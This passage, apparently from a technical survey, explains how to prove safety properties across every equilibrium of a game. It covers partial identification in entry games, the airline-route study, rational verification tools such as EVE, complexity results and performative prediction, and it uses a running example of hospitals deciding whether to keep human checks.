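Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, distinguished two problems that economists had treated as one. An incoherent model is logically inconsistent for some shocks, while an incomplete model allows several outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs. Earlier work had required exactly one outcome for every combination of shocks. Molinari (2020) points out in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that an entry game meets this requirement only if at least one firm's entry has no effect on the other, but economists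 usually want to measure that effect.

Some features of the outcome don't depend on selection. Here the probability that exactly one firm enters is 0.82, whichever firm it is, so an analyst can estimate the model from the number of firms that enter. But this works only if the firms are similar. If one firm is large and two are small, the large firm may enter alone in one equilibrium and the two small firms may enter in another.

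### What a selection rule adds to the proof

Suppose the analyst sees many such markets. Neither firm enters in 9% of them, both enter in 9%, and each firm enters alone in 41%. The analyst knows that a firm needs a shock above 0.3 to enter without a rival, but not the thresholds b₁ and b₂ that the shocks of firms 1 and 2 must exceed when the rival is in. The estimates of b₁ and b₂ depend on what the analyst assumes about contested markets, the ones with two equilibria.

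| Assumed rule for contested markets | b₁ | b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| each firm gets half | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| firm 1 gets all of them | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| firm 2 gets all of them | 0.59 | 0.78 |

All three rows fit the data exactly. If firm 1 gets every contested market and is still alone no more often than firm 2, it must be easier to deter, so its estimated threshold is higher. Economists have used rules such as giving each equilibrium a fixed probability or letting the incumbent or the most profitable firm move first. Molinari warns that the choice of rule can change the estimates considerably, and that theory and data may not favour any one rule. Any proof that uses the estimates therefore assumes the rule without proving it, even if the proof covers every equilibrium.

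### Keeping every payoff that fits

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, assume nothing about how an equilibrium is selected except that the selection probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An outcome must then occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium. These conditions are called moment inequalities because they bound averages in the data instead of fixing their exact values. The identified set consists of the parameter values that satisfy every condition the model implies.

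In the example, "both" occurs in 9% of markets, so (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) = 0.09. Firm 1 alone is an equilibrium if its shock is above 0.3 and firm 2's is below b₂, which has probability 0.7b₂. This must be at least 0.41, so b₂ is at least 0.59, and so is b₁. The identified set is therefore a piece of a curve that runs from the second row of the table through the first to the third. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) finds a similar arc in a similar game. Observing more markets of the same kind would not shorten the curve.

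A different kind of data would narrow the range of possible parameter values. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that the parameters of a two-firm game have only one possible value if, for each firm, some variable affects only that firm's profit and takes extreme enough values. When firm 2's variable is certain to keep it out of the market, firm 1 decides as if it had no rival, so its choices reveal its own payoffs.

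### Using everything the model implies

Bounds on one outcome at a time can miss information when there are more players or actions. Suppose a model implies that half of all markets end in A or B, and the other half in C or D. Each outcome can occur in 0 to 50% of markets. Data with 40% A, 40% B, 10% C and 10% D satisfy all four bounds, but A and B together occur in 80% of markets instead of the 50% the model implies.

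An identified set is sharp if it contains only parameter values that could have produced the data under some selection rule. In 2011, Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari, and separately Galichon and Henry, showed how to compute sharp sets for games like these. If players don't randomise, a parameter value belongs to the sharp set when, for every group of outcomes, the observed outcome falls in the group no more often than the model has an equilibrium there. With six firms there are 64 outcomes and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ groups to check, but most of these conditions are redundant. In a four-firm example that Molinari describes, 26 conditions give the same set as 512.

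Mixed strategies need a more general test, because the analyst sees only one random draw from the equilibrium. Suppose a firm's profit is its shock minus its threshold. Contested markets then have a third equilibrium, in which both firms randomise. If firms always play it, neither firm enters in 13% of markets instead of 9%. Beresteanu and colleagues' test gives each outcome a score. A parameter value passes if the average score in the data is no higher than the average the model would produce if the highest-scoring equilibrium always occurred. The sharp set contains the parameter values that pass for every possible scoring.

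*An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) obtains the same set for the two-firm game when it does not restrict equilibrium selection, and approximates the test with finite linear programs. Adding linear constraints lets it use partial knowledge about selection, for example that the two equilibria with a single firm are equally likely.

### Predicting the effect of a new policy

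A policy can change both which equilibria exist and which of them people play. Suppose a subsidy lowers every threshold in the entry game by 0.2. If firms don't randomise, the probability that neither firm enters falls from 0.09 to 0.01 for every parameter value in the identified set. The probability that only firm 1 enters, which was 0.41, is less certain.

| What the analyst assumes | Probability of "only firm 1" after the subsidy |
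| --- | --- |
| firms split contested markets equally, before and after | 0.37 |
| firms split contested markets as they did before, whatever that was | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| nothing about selection, before or after | 0.21 to 0.52 |

Most of the width in the last row comes from the possibility that the subsidy changes which equilibrium the firms play. That could happen if firm 1 hears about the subsidy first and moves into every contested market. Past data can't rule this out, because they only show how firms divided the markets under the old policy.

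*Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to construct confidence intervals for such counterfactual entry probabilities. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) develops a general method for analyzing counterfactuals without simulating outcomes from a model with several predictions. According to the paper, welfare and profits are harder to bound sharply because they often violate conditions that the standard method needs. Expected harm is probably hard to bound sharply for the same reason.

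### Which airlines fly which routes

Ciliberto and Tamer applied their method to 2,742 routes between American airports in the second quarter of 2001. The players were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized national airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers, so each route had 64 possible outcomes. An airline's profit depended on the route, its presence at the two airports, the detour through its nearest hub, its rivals on the route and a shock.

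For each candidate set of parameters, a computer drew shocks many times and checked which of the 64 outcomes were equilibria. Each draw raised the upper bound on the probability of every outcome that was an equilibrium, and also raised the lower bound if that outcome was the only equilibrium. The computer then measured how far the observed frequencies fell outside the bounds.

They first assumed, as earlier studies had, that all airlines affect one another equally. This makes the number of airlines on a route the same in every equilibrium. Under this assumption, the 95% confidence region for the effect of distance on profit ran from 4.4 to 7.0. When they let the effects differ between airlines, the region ran from 0.1 to 1.0, and the number of airlines differed between equilibria on 52% of routes. So the assumption that made the predicted number of airlines unique also seems to have distorted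 the estimated effect of distance, which has nothing to do with equilibrium selection.

The observed outcome was among the model's predicted equilibria on only about a third of routes. A safety proof that covers the predicted equilibria for each route must therefore also cover the shocks that the analyst doesn't see, or bound how often those shocks lead to a violation.

The study also predicted the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that limited flights from Dallas Love airport mostly to nearby states. On the 93 routes from that airport, the predicted probability that no airline flies a route fell by 0.62 to 0.65 across the estimated parameter set. This figure doesn't depend on which equilibrium is selected, because airlines only reduce one another's profits in the model, so an equilibrium with no airline is always the only one. Since selection can change which airlines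 move in, the study reports only an upper limit for each airline. For example, Southwest could serve as many as 47% of the newly served routes.

Two other versions of the model, one with independent shocks and one without airport presence, widen the range for unserved routes to between 0.57 and 0.74. The choice of model therefore mattered more than parameter uncertainty within any one version. Ciliberto and Tamer present the results as short-run predictions because they take each airline's network as given. After a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began selling connecting flights from the airport to 43 cities outside the old limits, which fits the predicted direction but not necessarily the predicted size.

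### When the analyst doesn't know what the players knew

The entry game assumes that firms know each other's shocks. If they don't, the estimates can be wrong or may not exist. In the one-hospital illustration, the hospital's payoff is 1 if it keeps the human check. If it drops the check, its payoff is v when the program is sound and 0 when it is faulty, and the two are equally likely. Suppose later audits show that the hospital dropped the check for every sound program and for 80% of the faulty ones.

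No value of v fits the data if we assume the hospital knew which programs were faulty, since it would never have dropped the check for a faulty one, or if we assume it knew nothing, since it would have treated sound and faulty programs alike. Bayes correlated equilibrium can fit the data because it allows for any signals the hospital might have received. Of the programs that ran unchecked, 5/9 were sound, so dropping the check was worth (5/9)v on average. The hospital preferred this to the 1 it would have got by keeping the check, so v is at least 1.8.

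Magnolfi and Roncoroni estimate games in this way, and *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, 2017) does so for auctions. The weaker assumption usually leaves a larger set of possible parameter values. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) adds the assumption that players can see one another's actions and don't want to change their own afterwards. In its application, the resulting set has at most 5% of the volume of the set under Bayes correlated equilibrium. It also finds that popular assumptions about information can leave the set empty. The extra assumption would suit hospitals whose policies are public, but not hospitals that keep them secret.

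Analysts can also weaken the assumption that players are in equilibrium. Molinari describes Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's study of entry games in which firms know one another's profits. In that study, assuming only that firms reason at least two steps ahead led to predictions similar to those of mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

### Stating a safety claim over the identified set

The safety property φ must now hold at every equilibrium for every parameter value in the identified set Θ, not just for one estimate. The margin argument isn't enough here, because points in Θ can be far apart.

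In the original two-hospital illustration, suppose the regulator knows the payoffs from keeping the check (3 or 0) but not the payoff d from dropping it. If ten years of records show both hospitals keeping their checks, and the hospitals were in equilibrium, the regulator can infer only that d is at most 3. "Both drop" is also an equilibrium whenever d is between 0 and 3, so the regulator can't prove from these records that every equilibrium is safe.

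A month in which a staff strike forced B to drop its check would be more informative about d than another ten years of normal records. If A knew about the strike and still chose to keep its check, d is at most 0, and "both drop" is not an equilibrium except in the borderline case d = 0. If A dropped its check too, d is at least 0, and "both drop" is an equilibrium. This inference assumes that A had time to respond and that both hospitals have the same payoffs.

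The regulator also has only a finite sample, so it knows Θ only approximately. A 95% confidence region covers its target in at least 95% of samples, and the target can be either the true parameter value or the whole of Θ. Ciliberto and Tamer report regions for the true value, which can be smaller than regions for all of Θ. Suppose Θ is a wide interval, and the analyst extends each end of the estimated interval just enough to miss the true end in 5% of samples. The region then misses any given value in Θ in at most 5% of samples, but it may fail to cover all of Θ in up to 10%.

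If φ holds at every equilibrium for every value in a region that covers the true parameter with 95% confidence, the regulator can be 95% confident that the real system satisfies φ. Molinari cites Henry and Onatski's warning that a policymaker who wants robust decisions may prefer a region that covers all of Θ. A regulator who publishes a worst case over Θ needs this stronger coverage, since a smaller region may leave out the worst point.

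A region for all the parameters can also be needlessly wide if the property depends on only one number. In Molinari's example of a regression with ten coefficients, a 95% interval for one coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. An interval derived from the region for all ten extends 4.28 standard errors.

### A small set can mean a wrong model

A small identified set makes a safety claim easier to prove, but the set can be small because the model is wrong. Suppose two firms each have an entry threshold of 0.3 without a rival and 0.7 with one, and they split contested markets equally. In half of all markets the firms have the same shock, perhaps because of local demand, and in the other half their shocks are independent. Neither firm enters in 19.5% of markets, both enter in 19.5%, and each is alone in 30.5%.

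An analyst who assumes that shocks are always independent, and that the firms have the same threshold without a rival, estimates that threshold at 0.44. The identified set for the threshold with a rival runs from 0.55 to 0.57, so the analyst concludes that a rival raises a firm's threshold by 0.10 to 0.13. The true increase is 0.40. The wrong model fits the data exactly, so no test of fit would reject it. An analyst who knew how often the shocks coincide, and that the threshold without a rival is 0.3, would get a range of 0.54 to 0.73 for the threshold with a rival. This range is about eight times as wide as the first and contains the true threshold.

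Larger errors can empty the set. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) states the usual rule that an empty set means the data reject the model. Smaller errors may only shrink the set, and Molinari warns that confidence regions can then look precise when they are wrong. For models that the data reject, she cites a proposal by Masten and Poirier to relax the doubtful assumptions just enough for some parameter value to fit and to report the resulting set.

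That proposal doesn't help when a wrong model fits the data, as in the example. Ciliberto and Tamer allowed for correlated shocks and estimated the correlations, but their confidence regions were wide. For a safety case, an analyst could repeat the proof over a range of correlations and report the weakest guarantee.

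## Can a computer check a property in every equilibrium?

An analyst who has a model, or a range of models that fit the data, still has to prove the safety property for every equilibrium of each one. If a model is finite, a computer can sometimes do this by searching.

Engineers already search hardware and software designs this way, using a method called model checking. They describe the system as a graph whose nodes are possible states and whose arrows are possible steps. A run is an endless path through the graph. A program either confirms that a property holds on every run or returns a run that violates it. Engineers often write the property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF p means that p happens infinitely often.

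Model checking covers runs that no agent would have reason to produce, while rational verification covers only equilibrium runs. For a property φ, E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies φ, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether every equilibrium does. A tool that solves E-Nash can also solve A-Nash, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium satisfies "not φ".

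### Two hospitals, week after week

In a repeated version of the hospital illustration, each hospital decides every week whether to keep or drop its human check, and sees what the other did. DK denotes a week in which A drops its check and B keeps its own, and KD, KK and DD are defined similarly. Each hospital wants regular weeks off, but only while the other is covering, so A's goal is GF DK and B's is GF KD. The safety property φ is that patients are never permanently left without any check, so weeks other than DD must keep happening.

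The hospitals could both drop their checks forever, so φ fails ordinary model checking. This run is also an equilibrium, because if B drops its check every week, A can't bring about a DK week and so gains nothing by changing. A-Nash is therefore false. E-Nash is true because the hospitals could also take turns, and both would then reach their goals.

Now suppose a regulator adds a rule that if one hospital drops its check while the other keeps its own, the first must keep its check the following week. Both can still drop their checks forever, so φ still fails model checking. But both dropping forever is no longer an equilibrium, because A would gain by keeping its check for one week, which forces B to keep its own the next week while A drops its check.

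### How EVE searches

EVE, the tool that Gutierrez and colleagues built, settles such questions in four steps.

1. **Translate the goals.** EVE turns each goal into an automaton that follows the run and gives each state a number. A player reaches its goal if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. For hospital A, DK gets 0 and the other three states get 1.
2. **Find where the others can punish each player.** For each player, EVE treats everyone else as one opponent whose only aim is to stop that player. The states from which the opponent can succeed are the player's punishment region. Without the regulator's rule, A's region contains all four states, because B can always drop its check. With the rule, the region is empty, because A can get a DK week within three weeks of any state, whatever plan B follows.
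3. **Guess who reaches their goals.** EVE tries every possible set of winners. A loser has no reason to deviate only if every deviation leads into its punishment region. EVE therefore deletes the states outside each loser's region, and any joint move from which a loser could leave its region by changing its own action.
4. **Search what is left.** EVE looks for a run on which all the winners reach their goals and φ fails. If it finds one, it has a counterexample, in which the players follow that run and punish anyone who deviates. If it finds none for any set of winners, φ holds in every equilibrium.

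Without the rule, EVE would try the case with no winners, delete nothing and find the run in which both hospitals drop their checks forever. With the rule, EVE deletes the whole graph in any case that includes a loser. That leaves only the case in which both hospitals win, where DK and KD weeks both keep happening, so φ can't fail. Equilibria exist because the hospitals can take turns, so A-Nash is now true.

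The stronger property "the hospitals never both drop their checks" still fails with the rule. The hospitals could both drop their checks in the first week and take turns from then on. Both would reach their goals, so neither would have a reason to deviate. Long-run goals don't constrain any particular week, so a regulator who can't accept even one DD week has to forbid it directly.

EVE also assumes that players don't randomise, so its guarantee doesn't cover mixed equilibria. It further assumes that players can see one another's actions. With imperfect information and more than two players, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

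### When there is no equilibrium to check

The answer to A-Nash is automatically yes if the game has no equilibrium, which can happen when players don't randomise. An analyst should therefore run EVE's separate test to check that an equilibrium exists before trusting a yes answer.

The result of that test can depend on what the tool lets players react to. In a three-player example, EVE found an equilibrium where PRALINE and MCMAS found none. Strategies in PRALINE and MCMAS can respond only to the states a run has passed through, while strategies in EVE can also respond to the actions that led there. Because PRALINE and MCMAS found no equilibrium, an analyst who relied on either could have "proved" that any property holds in every equilibrium of this game.

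A property can also hold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium only because the game has none. Such an equilibrium requires each player's plan to remain optimal after any history. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this problem the "temptation of chaos". Mean-payoff games, where a player's payoff is the long-run average of its rewards, always have a Nash equilibrium but may have no subgame-perfect one. In his example, one player always receives 0, yet the claim that it receives more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium is true because there are none.

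Brice's remedy is to find the smallest ε such that, under some set of strategies, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. He then requires the property to hold for every such set of strategies. In his example the smallest ε is 1, and the check rejects the false claim.

### Threats and proposed strategies

The Nash equilibria that EVE checks rely on threats of punishment, and carrying out a punishment can hurt the punisher too. Subgame-perfect equilibria exclude threats that nobody would carry out, so a property can hold in all of them but fail in some Nash equilibrium. In the repeated hospital game without the rule, the bad equilibrium is still subgame-perfect. If each hospital plans to drop its check every week whatever happens, neither can gain by deviating at any point.

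*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) covers the case where engineers know how one participant will behave because they wrote its program. The problem is to check whether the program meets its specification against every rational response by the others. Building the program's internal states into the graph turns this into a question about every equilibrium of a larger game.

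They also consider the easier problem of checking whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium. Their method follows the proposed run alongside a second run in which one player deviates, and checks whether any player gains by deviating. For most of the games they study, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. A regulator who recommends taking turns could therefore quickly check that neither hospital would gain by abandoning the plan, but this would only show that some equilibrium is safe.

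Checking a property in every equilibrium is harder in the same games, and it is undecidable in one class of them, energy games, where each player tries to keep a resource such as fuel or money from running out.

### How the difficulty grows

If goals and properties can be any LTL formulas, E-Nash and A-Nash are both complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm must, in the worst case, take time that grows roughly like 2^(2^n). This is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and over 4 billion for n = 5. The running time of EVE's algorithm grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals, exponentially with the number of players, and only polynomially with the number of states.

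*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that simpler goals make the check much easier. One useful class, GR(1), contains statements of the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening". The goals and the property φ in the hospital example fit this form.

| Players' goals | Property to check | Difficulty of E-Nash |
| --- | --- | --- |
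| any LTL formula | any LTL formula | doubly exponential time |
| GR(1) | any LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| mean payoff | any LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A-Nash is as hard as E-Nash in the first four rows. In the last row, a single equilibrium that violates the property is a short proof that the answer to A-Nash is "no", but "yes" answers probably don't all have short proofs.

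Tests by Gutierrez and colleagues show the practical limits. In one protocol, servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates, and the tools checked whether at least one server keeps returning to its clients in every equilibrium. With four servers, EVE took 1.4 seconds, PRALINE about nine minutes and MCMAS about 55 minutes. EVE took under six minutes with six servers but exceeded the two-hour limit with seven, although the model had only 128 states and 2,187 transitions. On a second protocol, with eight players but only nine states, EVE took about 12 minutes. Most of the time was spent translating the goals and the model, so in practice short goals matter more than a faster search.

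### Games written as a table

Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that several questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard even for two players and an ordinary payoff table. One is whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a stated payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm strengthened these results in 2008 by showing that even approximating the highest total payoff of any Nash equilibrium is NP-hard.

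"No equilibrium reaches this level" is an "every equilibrium" claim, so a fast general method of certifying such claims would solve NP-hard problems. A computer can still handle small payoff tables. With two players, an algorithm can try every pair of sets of strategies they might use. There are about a million pairs when each player has ten strategies, and about 10¹⁸ when each has thirty.

Gilboa and Zemel also found that the same kinds of questions become easy for correlated equilibria. Let p(s) be the probability of outcome s, and u_i(s) player i's payoff there. In a correlated equilibrium, a player told to choose x must not gain by choosing y instead:

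Σ p(s) · [u_i(s) − u_i(y, s_−i)] ≥ 0, summed over the outcomes s in which i chooses x.

There is one such inequality for each player and each pair of strategies x and y. These inequalities, together with the requirement that the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1, define a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. The probability of harm is a linear function of p, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, and a linear program can find it. This maximum is also an upper bound for every Nash equilibrium.

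In the version of the hospital illustration where the hospitals treat the same patients in turn, a hospital's payoff is 2 if it keeps its check. If it drops the check, its payoff is 3 if the other hospital keeps its own and 0 if it doesn't. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of KK, KD, DK and DD. A will follow an instruction to drop its check only if it expects a payoff of at least 2 from doing so, which means 3c ≥ 2(c + d), or c ≥ 2d. Likewise, b ≥ 2d for B. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, 5d is at most 1, so both hospitals drop their checks at most 20% of the time.

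Like the linear programs for price of anarchy bounds, a larger program of this kind supplies weights that prove its bound. But the bound is looser than necessary for Nash equilibria, where both hospitals drop their checks at most 1/9 (about 11%) of the time. If the regulator's limit were 15%, every Nash equilibrium would meet it, but the linear program could not prove this.

The method also needs a list of every outcome. A game with two players and 100 strategies each has 10,000 outcomes and gives 19,800 inequalities, a routine size for a linear program. A game that lasts many weeks has far more strategies, since each strategy specifies a response to every possible history.

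### Systems with chance

Real systems also involve chance events, such as random machine failures. Stochastic games model these systems with probabilities for the next state. PRISM-games is a tool for such models, and *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how its extensions compute an equilibrium with the highest total payoff when the probabilities are known. This helps a designer who can install the strategies, but it doesn't rule out bad equilibria.

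Even checking a proposed equilibrium can be hard. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study games with a fixed number of steps where each agent wants to reach certain states. They show that checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium takes only polynomial memory, while checking a Nash equilibrium is complete for exponential time. This is surprising because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The results differ because a computer can do much of the subgame-perfect check in parallel, while some steps of the Nash check have to follow one another.

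For stochastic games with no fixed number of steps, it is undecidable whether some Nash equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff within a stated range. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) notes that this remains true with only ten players and when the game is certain to end eventually.

The problem becomes decidable if players must choose actions based only on the current state. It is then about as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, according to *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025). But a safety proof that uses this restriction doesn't cover equilibria in which players remember who deviated and punish them.

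Henzinger and Thejaswini instead let players use memory but settle for approximate answers. In a game that is certain to end, what happens after enough steps hardly affects expected payoffs. They can therefore replace any equilibrium with strategies that follow it for a limited time and then depend only on the current state. For each set of strategies, the algorithm needs only two numbers per player, the expected payoff and the most the player could get by deviating. It covers the possible combinations of these numbers with small cubes and checks each one. This takes exponential time, but greater precision adds relatively little time.

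The algorithm always returns "yes" if an equilibrium with the stated payoffs exists, so a "no" proves that there is none. An analyst could add an imaginary player who has no choices and receives a payoff of 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, then check whether any equilibrium gives that player an expected payoff above, say, 0.01. A "no" would show that the chance of harm is at most 1% in every equilibrium. A "yes" could be a false alarm, because the algorithm may also return "yes" when the strategies are only nearly in equilibrium or the chance of harm is just under the limit.

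## What has been proven for predictions that change what they predict?

People respond to published predictions as well as to one another, and whoever makes the predictions may then update them. In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, developed a theory of machine learning with this feedback, called performative prediction.

Their opening example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the outcomes, it learns from data that the old model helped produce.

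### Stable models

Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss (a measure of its error) on a data point z. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining on that data returns the same model, so an owner who ignores that a different model would change the data again has no reason to switch. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces.

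A variation on the hospital illustration has many hospitals and a forecaster who publishes the probability θ that a hospital will drop its human check. Hospitals are more willing to drop their checks if they expect others to, and the share that does so is 3θ² − 2θ³. The outcome is 1 if a hospital drops its check and 0 if it keeps it, and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The best forecast for any set of outcomes is then the share of hospitals that dropped their checks, so a stable forecast must satisfy θ = 3θ² − 2θ³. The three solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1.

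Each of these forecasts is exactly right once published. The safety property "fewer than 60% of hospitals drop their checks" holds for the first two but fails for the third.

Suppose the forecaster retrains by publishing the last observed share as the next forecast. Starting from 0.4, the forecasts fall to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20 and approach 0. Starting from 0.6, they rise to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80 and approach 1. The forecast 1/2 is stable, but after even the smallest error, retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

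### When there is only one stable model

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers.

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two distributions is the average distance that data points must move to turn one into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference between the two shares.
- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss, as the model varies, changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data point or the model.
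- **Strong convexity, γ.** The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit of change in the model, so the loss curve is a bowl without flat stretches.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Write G(θ) for the best model on the data D(θ). With one parameter, and leaving aside models at the edge of the allowed range, the argument is:

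1. Take two models θ and θ′ a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd.
2. At any given model, the slope of the average loss therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. The slope on D(θ′) is zero at G(θ′), its lowest point. On D(θ), the slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most βεd.
4. That slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance from G(θ), so G(θ) and G(θ′) are at most (εβ/γ)d apart.

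Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, there can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. The contraction property in robust mechanism design applies the same idea to people's misreports.

For the squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the illustration, ε is the steepest slope of the response curve, which is 1.5 at θ = 1/2, so the theorem doesn't apply. If 20% of hospitals always drop their checks for lack of staff, 20% always keep them, and the other 60% respond to the forecast as before, the share that drops them is 0.2 + 0.6(3θ² − 2θ³). The steepest slope is then 0.9, so the theorem applies. The only stable forecast is 1/2, so the safety property holds at every stable forecast.

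The guarantee doesn't apply to the forecasts made on the way to the stable one. If the forecaster starts by predicting that every hospital will drop its check, 80% do so. Over the next six rounds of retraining, the share falls to about 74%, 70%, 67%, 65%, 63% and 61%, so the property fails seven times before it first holds. The theorem guarantees only that the distance from 1/2 shrinks by at least a tenth in each round. At that rate, the share would take 16 rounds to fall below 60%.

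### A single stable model can be unsafe

A unique stable model helps a safety proof only if that model is safe, and whether it is safe can depend on small details of the response to its predictions. The cases in the table differ only in how many hospitals ignore the forecast.

| Always drop | Always keep | Respond to the forecast | Stable forecasts | Do fewer than 60% drop at every stable forecast? |
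| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0, 0.5 and 1 | no |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.5 | yes |
| 22% | 18% | 60% | about 0.66 | no |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 1 | no |

In the last row, the theorem guarantees that retraining will lead every hospital to drop its check. The third row shows that the proof tolerates little error. If two percentage points more hospitals always drop their checks, the stable share rises from 50% to about 66%, because each extra drop raises the next forecast, which leads to more drops. Feedback can multiply an error in the response curve by up to 1/(1 − εβ/γ), which is 10 here. If only 30% of hospitals responded to the forecast, the multiplier would be at most about 1.8. A safety case should therefore aim for εβ/γ well below 1.

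The stable model may not even be good for its owner. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data point. The bound is useful when people respond weakly. If only 5% of hospitals responded to the forecast, ε would be 0.075, and the stable and optimal forecasts would be at most 0.15 apart. With 60% responding, the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because two forecasts between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart.

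In that case, with 20% always dropping and 20% always keeping their checks, the stable forecast of 1/2 is the worst one the forecaster could publish. Its average loss is 0.25, because half the hospitals drop their checks and the forecast doesn't identify which ones. A forecast of 0.91 would lead about 79% of hospitals to drop their checks, and the average loss would fall to about 0.18 because a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict. A forecast of 0.09 would have the same loss but lead only 21% to drop their checks. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy would be indifferent between these two forecasts, although only one violates the safety property.

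*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that retraining can lead to the model with the highest loss, even when it is certain to converge. In the paper's example, a model θ produces the data point z = εθ, and its loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, the best model for a data point z is θ = z. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies θ by 0.75, and the model approaches 0. But the loss of a deployed model on its own data is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the lowest possible loss is −25, while retraining approaches a loss of 0. This gap grows without limit as the range widens.

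The same happens in this example whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues show that below γ/(2β), a model's loss on the data its deployment produces is convex, provided the data vary with the model in a suitably regular way. The owner can then search for the optimal model directly. But the loss in these results measures the owner's errors, so a regulator who cares about patients would have to check the safety property separately at the optimal model too.

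### Beyond the threshold

If ε is γ/β or more, there may still be a single stable model, but retraining may never reach it. Perdomo and colleagues show that each of their conditions is needed to guarantee convergence. For example, let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so γ is 0. The only stable model is 0, but retraining from anywhere else jumps between −1 and 1 forever for any positive ε.

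*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on only the latest data can't in general converge faster than the 2020 theorem guarantees. Keeping old data can help slightly. Under a different measure of sensitivity, training on the average of the last two data sets can extend the range in which convergence is guaranteed by about 15%.

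Finding a stable model by other methods is also hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models with many parameters, finding even one approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. This holds even for a squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the model, when ρ = εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, for instance, hard cases exist with ρ no more than about 1.07.

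The reason is that many hard problems can be turned into the problem of finding stable models. In their simplest class of problems, the data point is g(θ) for some continuous function g, and the stable models are exactly the points where g(θ) = θ. Finding a game's Nash equilibria can be reduced to finding such points, so a general method for checking a property at every stable model could also be used to check it at every Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about g only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

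These are worst-case results and don't affect the hospital forecast. That forecast is a single number, so an analyst who knows the response curve can draw it and see where it crosses the diagonal. Fast methods can also still find approximately stable models when ρ is slightly above 1. The tolerance limits how far above 1 ρ can be, so an owner who wants more precision needs weaker feedback.

### Randomising between models

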